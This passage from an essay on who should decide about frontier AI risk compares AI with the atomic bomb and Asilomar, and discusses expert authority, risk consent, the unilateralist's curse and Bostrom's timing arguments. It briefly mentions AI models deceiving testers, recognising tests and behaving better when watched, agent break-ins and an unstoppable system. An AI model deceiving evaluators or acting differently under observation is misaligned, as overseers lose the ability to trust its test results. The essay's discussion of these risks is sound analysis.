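Critics object to the same narrowness. Senator Edward Kennedy said in 1975 that the scientists had been making public policy "in private", since they alone had imposed the pause and lifted it. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay on gene editing, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue that the scientists at Asilomar defined the danger as an accidental escape, a problem they were equipped to solve. This left little room to ask who would own the technique, what purposes it should serve, or whether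 some uses were wrong even if the laboratory was safe. When the public joined the debate, it could only react to a question that others had chosen. Hurlbut has also argued that scientists retell Asilomar as a story in which they see the future first and the law lags behind, which makes it seem natural for them to lead the next debate as well.

Biological weapons are the clearest example of what people can miss when they ask a narrow question. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* calls the threat of these weapons one of the most significant but least studied aspects of the Asilomar meeting. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly starting to use the new genetics for weapons. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA in those years, told the Crimson that people had worried too much about accidents and completely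 ignored deliberate misuse.

But the citizens' board worked on a narrow question too. Sullivan had asked it about public health, and it wrote that the "philosophical issues" lay beyond its remit. It reached nearly the same answer as the scientists, so participation changed the technical rules only modestly. Participation had a larger effect on who could enforce those rules, because a city official with no stake in the research could now close a laboratory. Jasanoff and her colleagues are therefore right that whoever chooses the question has great power, but giving citizens a narrow question still had some value.

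### What AI's developers borrow

People in AI draw on both histories, and tend to pick the one that supports the policy they favour. Those who want to move fast cite the Manhattan Project. In 2019 Altman told a journalist that OpenAI aspired to the project's scale of ambition. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a similar project to build artificial general intelligence. A year later the White House compared its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition". None of the three emphasised that Germany, the original project's rival, turned out not to be close to building a bomb.

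Those who want restraint cite the international oversight that followed the atomic bomb. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example for overseeing AI. The agency is a precedent for inspection across borders, but it opened 12 years after Hiroshima. Its inspectors also track uranium and plutonium, which nobody can copy, whereas someone can steal an AI model by copying it and leave the original in place.

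Asilomar appeals to researchers who hope to govern themselves. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers, executives and academics to the same conference centre, where they agreed on 23 principles. Musk and Hassabis signed them, and the institute cited them in its 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. That year Anthropic also borrowed the idea of matching containment to risk, modelling its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. At the time Anthropic decided which level applied to its own models, whereas in Cambridge a health commissioner could overrule Harvard.

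The table compares the three technologies as they stood during the main warnings.

| | Atomic bomb, 1945–46 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–77 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The US government | Mostly universities, with public grants | Private companies |
| Evidence of harm at the time | Two destroyed cities, from August 1945 | None | Real present harms and break-ins by AI agents, but no catastrophe |
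| Visibility | Secret until Hiroshima | Published research, invisible organisms | Public products, hidden training and internal use |
| Cost of entry | About $2 billion and a national effort | A laboratory and a few trained people | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and far less to run a copied model |
| Commercial pressure | Almost none | Weak at first, strong by 1980 | Intense |
| Route for the public | None before Hiroshima, then Congress | Congress, and city councils with powers over health | Legislatures, courts and local votes on data centres |

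The biggest practical difference between these cases and AI is ownership. In 1946 Congress could give a civilian commission control of nuclear weapons because the government already owned them. Thirty years later the NIH could impose rules on most gene-splicing laboratories as a condition of their grants. Frontier AI developers own their models and don't depend on federal research money, so a government has to regulate them, and they can oppose regulation by lobbying and suing. Berg foresaw this difficulty in 2008, when he wrote that scientists and the public should agree on rules early because "it will simply be too late" once company scientists dominate a field.

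Biogen's history suggests that he was slightly too gloomy. The company accepted the city's rules because it badly wanted to be near two universities, and because the rules were already in place when it arrived. Frontier AI developers also need things that governments control, such as sites and electricity. But refusing a data centre wouldn't protect a town from the danger that most worries the developers, because that danger would reach it from a data centre in any other town. In Cambridge, the people who could close the laboratory were also the ones an escaped organism would have harmed first.

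Neither history shows how dangerous AI is. The physicists and biologists sounded much alike beforehand, but the physicists were right about the bomb and the arms race, while the biologists' fears of an accidental epidemic were greatly exaggerated. Anyone who says that AI is like the bomb, or like recombinant DNA, is already assuming how dangerous it is.

The biologists began with strict containment and did experiments, and by 1977 specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. The NIH began to relax its rules substantially at the end of 1978. Amodei hopes to use a slowdown in a similar way, to study misbehaviour in models not yet powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The method is harder to apply to AI because an advanced model, unlike a bacterium, may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. A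 good laboratory result is therefore weaker evidence about an AI model than it was about *E. coli*.

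## Who has the right to decide on a risk to everyone

In Cambridge, a city council and a board of residents settled a local risk. No council represents everyone at risk of extinction, and many of those who know most about the danger from AI work for the companies that create it. It is tempting to leave the decision to them. The argument for this kind of guardianship runs as follows:

1. The stakes are extreme, so a wrong decision could be fatal to everyone.
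2. The right decision depends on technical knowledge.
3. Most people lack that knowledge.
4. Experts should therefore decide.

Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, traced the idea of rule by guardians to Plato and Confucius, and also found it in Lenin's doctrine of a party that knows the laws of history. He gave the lecture in Santiago, when Chile had been under military rule for more than eleven years. He chose nuclear weapons because the case for guardians is stronger there than on almost any other subject.

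Extreme stakes can also be a reason for popular control. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* argues that starting a nuclear war can't be "the one decision we exempt" from popular rule, because it is probably the most consequential decision a state can make.

Dahl accepted that most people lack the technical knowledge needed to set nuclear policy, but denied that this knowledge is enough. Setting policy also requires moral judgments, such as how much risk of war is justified to deter an enemy, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. He saw no reason to think that weapons planners were better at these judgments than other people, and suspected that their training might even dull their moral sense. Similarly, an AI researcher may be able to estimate how often a model deceives its testers, but that skill doesn't equip her to judge how great a risk of extinction a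 cure for cancer would justify.

Dahl's best example is a choice between two strategies. An all-or-nothing strategy offers a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but a war would kill nearly all Americans. A damage-limiting strategy makes war much more likely, but a war would kill about a quarter of Americans. Suppose the chance of war is 10 per cent under the all-or-nothing strategy and 40 per cent under the other. Expected deaths are then about 10 per cent of the population under either strategy. An expert can calculate this, but Dahl thought expertise could not determine whether to prefer a small chance of losing nearly everyone or a larger chance of losing a quarter of the population.

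He also collected examples of practical failures by experts. In 1982 the centre that would have warned America of a missile attack still had no reliable backup power. No president could open the briefcase of coded messages he would need to order a nuclear strike, according to the official who looked after it from Johnson's presidency to Carter's. These examples show that guardians make mistakes, but they don't show that voters would make fewer.

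Dahl accepted giving experts power as long as it wasn't permanent. A democracy can take back a decision it has delegated to an agency, but people ruled by guardians can recover it only by revolution. By this test, a licensing agency for AI would be compatible with democracy. The public never delegated the decision to frontier developers, but Congress could still take it from them by passing a law. A law would no longer help once someone had built a system that nobody could switch off.

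### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund rejects the guardians' conclusion even if all their premises are true. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, because knowing better than others does not give someone the right to decide for them.

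The argument also needs the premise that expertise confers authority. In an online debate, Estlund's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) considered a proposal to give more power to economists or college graduates. He replied that some reasonable citizens could doubt that these groups know best, so nobody could expect all citizens to accept their authority.

The economist Bryan Caplan answered Estlund in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" seems a much better reason to rule than "because there are more of us". He also suspected Estlund of circular reasoning, since a rule that expertise counts only when people generally accept it comes close to assuming democracy from the start. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) that Estlund's reasoning doesn't rule out every form of expert government,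 though, like Estlund, he doubted that greater expertise always justifies greater authority.

Caplan's reply would be stronger if people could tell who knows best. Daniel Viehoff argued in *Authority and Expertise* that citizens of a diverse society normally either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different experts. On AI, for example, Hinton and Bengio fear extinction while LeCun dismisses the idea, so a citizen who resolved to obey the experts would have to use her own judgment to choose between them.

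### Impatient voters and people not yet born

Guardians can also argue that voters are short-sighted. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. The researchers estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage. A government that wants to be re-elected therefore has a reason to spend too little on preventing catastrophes.

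Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who then studied existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge, reply in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that citizens are often more cautious than their governments. They cite surveys that found little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change. The historical evidence is more mixed, since most Americans approved of the atomic bombings of Japan. But polls from autumn 2026 fit the claim, because most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Other decision-makers may also be no more patient than voters. Frontier developers compete in a race where a lead of a few months matters, a shorter horizon than a congressman's two-year term.

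Guardians can act faster than voters, which helps when a danger already exists and must be stopped. Legislators can allow for that by agreeing on emergency rules in advance, as Scarry recommended. Speed matters less when somebody wants permission to create a new danger. If a town takes a year to decide whether to allow a fireworks factory, the main result is a year without the factory. That delay does harm only if a rival will build the factory anyway or if people suffer without it.

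The guardians' most serious argument concerns people who aren't born yet. They can't vote, and extinction would prevent them from ever living. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people if humanity stays on Earth, or more than a million for each person alive today, though they are wary of such figures. If future people's interests count equally, today's voters are a tiny minority with their own interests at stake.

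But future people didn't choose the guardians either and can't dismiss them. A democracy can give future people an advocate without the power to rule. In 2015 Wales created a commissioner who reviews how public bodies treat future generations but can't overrule those bodies. Existential risk from AI also differs from a slow problem such as nuclear waste. If the danger is only a few years away, as the developers say, today's voters would die too, so most of them have a strong selfish reason to prevent it.

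### Eighty-two million expected deaths

Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm without their agreement. A project with a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people has an expected toll of 0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million deaths, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. This figure is an average, because the project would kill either everyone or no one. At the median AI researcher's estimate of 5 per cent, the expected toll is 410 million.

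Such probabilities are uncertain, and very low ones need particular care. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If one such calculation in a thousand is flawed, and the chance of disaster in those cases is really one in a thousand, possible flaws alone add a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case.

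Someone must also decide how small a risk must be to be acceptable. When physicists assessed whether an earlier collider could destroy the Earth, Adrian Kent objected in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the managers of such experiments chose which scientists to consult, and that those scientists applied their own standards of acceptable risk. Those standards might match neither public opinion nor the views of risk specialists. AI companies similarly write their own safety thresholds.

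Even a correct estimate of the risk doesn't show whether the benefits can justify it. A utilitarian would add up everyone's expected gains and losses and go ahead if the total were positive. Critics object that this lets one person's gain offset another person's death.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a stricter test in 2003. He argued that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that the right must have exceptions or nobody could drive a car. On his view, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving can pass this test because drivers endanger one another about equally and all benefit from the roads. AI currently fails it because a farmer in Malawi faces the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in San Francisco, but she imposes no such risk on him and has no guarantee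 of any benefit. A binding promise to share the gains would bring AI closer to passing.

Contractualists, who mostly follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether an act fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare individual complaints instead of totals, so many small gains can't outweigh one person's death. They disagree about how to treat chances of harm. Some judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand, so they might accept a 1 per cent chance of death for someone who stands to gain many years of life. Others judge it by what eventually happens to each person, so they would object to giving everyone in the world a medicine that kills 1 per cent of its users, because 82 million people would almost certainly die for the others' benefit. Extinction would be different because nobody would survive to benefit. Even contractualists who judge by prospects require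 the gamble to be good for each person, not just on average, and a healthy child has much more to lose from it than a dying man.

Even a gamble worth taking usually requires the consent of the people it puts at risk, as an operation does. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Émile Torres imagines the head of McDonald's announcing a 25 per cent chance that everyone who eats its burgers in the next year will drop dead. Torres thinks the authorities would rush to arrest him. If anything, the comparison understates the case against AI developers, because people could avoid the risk by not eating the burgers.

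Altman once made the same objection. He told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a governance board, because if he weren't involved he would ask why these people "get to decide what happens to me". Torres notes that OpenAI never did this.

### Everyone's consent or a majority's

If building superintelligence required everyone's consent, each of 8.2 billion people would have a veto. Even if only one person in a million objected, there would be 8,200 vetoes. In his 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström concedes that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, which even he might find "a bit much". He asks instead for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

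A universal veto could also be unjust, because one person could keep a treatment from everyone who wanted it. Its defenders might reply that people have a right not to be endangered, but no right to have others invent cures for them. This reply is plausible when an inventor gives up, but less so when a government forbids the research.

Elected governments accept many risks on people's behalf, such as those from airlines and power stations, without asking every citizen. Most people accept this, partly because voters can correct a mistake at the next election and partly because most of the people who bear the risk can vote. Neither reason applies to extinction. Since nobody could correct the mistake, legislators might require more than a simple majority to approve such a risk. Amending the US Constitution, for example, normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters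 of the states.

It is harder to include people in other countries. The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Medieval lawyers had a similar maxim from Roman law, that what touches all must be approved by all. A common objection is that nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until it is made. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that if possible effects count, almost everyone should have a vote on almost everything. That conclusion is correct for decisions that risk extinction, though it sounds absurd for a local bus route.

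Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so an Act of Congress on superintelligence would decide for the 96 per cent who can't vote for Congress. The United Nations General Assembly includes nearly every country, but it gives Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people the same vote as India's 1.4 billion, and many of its delegates represent governments that came to power without free elections. A treaty among the major powers would cover more of the people at risk than any national law, though it would represent the citizens of dictatorships only in name. A global assembly chosen by lot could find out what those citizens want, but it couldn't bind their rulers. Even so, an American law would represent far more of the people at risk than a decision by one company's board.

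### Five developers and one mistake

Another weakness of national decisions is that a project can go ahead in whichever country judges it most favourably. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this makes harmful projects too likely even when everyone means well. Nick Bostrom is the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many readers to the danger from AI.

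In their model, *N* agents can each launch a project without the others' agreement. Each agent estimates the project's value and launches it if the estimate is positive. Suppose the project is in fact harmful, and each agent independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one launches it is:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If five AI developers each independently have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 per cent. With 20 developers it is 88 per cent. This can happen even if no developer is greedy or careless, because the most optimistic one decides for everybody.

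The calculation assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent. But they hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and run similar tests, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If they always erred together, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 10 per cent. Competition could raise that chance, because a developer who expects a rival to go ahead may judge its own system more leniently. If each developer's chance of error rose to 20 per cent, and the errors were still independent, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 67 per cent.

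A shared decision rule would change the result. The table compares four rules, assuming that each developer also has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe project dangerous.

| Rule | A dangerous project goes ahead | A safe project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer may go ahead | 41% | 0.001% |
| One developer decides for all five | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of the five decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
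| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A single guardian is better at stopping dangerous projects than five developers who act alone, but a majority vote is much better than either. Requiring unanimity reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic developer then decides for everyone instead of the most optimistic. If all five share a blind spot, a vote among them won't reveal it, which is a reason to include voters from outside the industry.

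Bostrom and colleagues give another reason to include people who can't launch a project in the decision about it. Some of them lack the means only because they thought the project harmful and never developed them, so a vote among those who can launch it leaves out some of the sceptics. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote might include everyone the project would affect, but leave the question open. OpenAI's proposal that laboratories agree on limits to superintelligence has the same weakness, since a company that refused on principle to build such systems would have no part in the agreement.

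They concede that history doesn't clearly favour their advice to defer to the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, emphasises this concession. But societies have been able to benefit from the successes of people who defied the group because those societies survived the failures. Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, caused lasting damage to farmland, but Australians could still learn from his mistake, which would be impossible after extinction.

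### When delay costs lives

If AI would cure diseases, as its developers promise, then delay is also a risk, because people will die while others debate whether to build it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing.

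His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises average life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97 per cent

This high limit depends on a very large extension of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

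In practice people can also choose when to build superintelligence. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76 per cent of the world's population. If superintelligence would end all deaths at once, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would save lives on average only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. In Bostrom's fuller models, which allow for progress in safety research, the best choice is often to wait months or a few years, but to launch immediately if the risk is already low. He prefers to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause before releasing it fully. He also accepts that a longer wait could make sense if less powerful AI, or ordinary medicine, slowed ageing first.

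These calculations omit future generations, which Bostrom leaves for later work. Häggström objects that they also omit consent. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, and calls it paternalism to gamble with their lives because a model implies that they should accept the risk.

The comparison with surgery fails because a heart patient weighs her own odds and consents for herself, whereas superintelligence would put 8.2 billion people at risk at once. If it added 20 years to each life, a 90-year-old with four years left would gain on average at any risk below 83 per cent, but a ten-year-old with 70 years left would gain only at risks below 22 per cent. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable, and that giving priority to the worst off favours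 developing superintelligence sooner. That is a real argument for haste, but it doesn't establish who should settle the conflict between these groups.

It matters who makes this trade, because a person's own interests can distort it. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* concludes, on speculative assumptions, that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish decision-makers should be willing to accept even larger risks. Musk has said he would like to be alive to see superintelligence even if it turns out badly. People are free to take such a gamble with their own lives, and regulators sometimes let dying patients try unapproved drugs because the patients endanger mainly themselves. Superintelligence could not be offered only to the dying, so its risks would fall on everyone.

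The harm caused by delay is a good reason for governments to decide promptly, and for any vote or assembly to include people who are old or seriously ill. It doesn't entitle a company to decide for those people or for the ten-year-old.

### Surveillance or a vote

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom argued that some dangers would require far more control than democracies now have. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, and one person in a million wanted to use one, there would be 8,200 potential bombers, and a majority vote wouldn't stop them. Bostrom concluded that such a world would need extremely effective policing and global governance. In one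 scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that officials monitor.

Bostrom presented this as an option to weigh if the hypothesis were true, so Cremer and Kemp go too far in describing it as his preferred solution. But they have reason to fear that an aspiring autocrat could use it, because Bostrom writes in the article's policy section that some scenarios would require worldwide surveillance before the technology exists. Cremer and Kemp add that the people who control surveillance, in armies, large technology firms and powerful states, are often the ones creating the dangers.

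They would rather stop a dangerous technology, which Bostrom calls "hardly realistic", than watch everybody who might use it. They point to a 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have discouraged further research. This shows that governments can give up a technology, but few companies expected to earn trillions of dollars from weather modification.

Cremer and Kemp also object that a small group of researchers has defined catastrophe for everyone else. Bostrom's original definition of existential catastrophe could include a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology, though many people would consider that future a success. Cremer and Kemp therefore want researchers to submit policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies and then wait for approval from a wider group of citizens, who would bear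 the risk.

They expect democracy to restrain extreme measures, but the Patriot Act, which they cite as a warning about emergency powers, passed an elected Senate by 98 votes to 1. Frightened citizens and their representatives may want extreme measures, but they can also change their minds, as Congress did in 2015 when it ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, wrote that AI safety's mainly technical agenda couldn't answer critical questions, and called for a "sociotechnical" approach. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying a system's risks as part of the wider social systems to which it belongs. The approach differs from Bostrom's urn, in which the danger lies in the ball, no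 matter who draws it.

Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, objected in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* to using one term for both a threat to civilisation and complaints about who appears in AI-generated pictures. He is right that the two differ greatly in scale, but researchers who study only extinction can miss other important dangers. Lazar, in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, warns that they offer no guidance for the likelier futures in which humanity survives but society changes irreversibly. For example, a company might solve the technical problem by building a superintelligence that followed its instructions perfectly, but everyone else would have to live with whatever the company told it to do.
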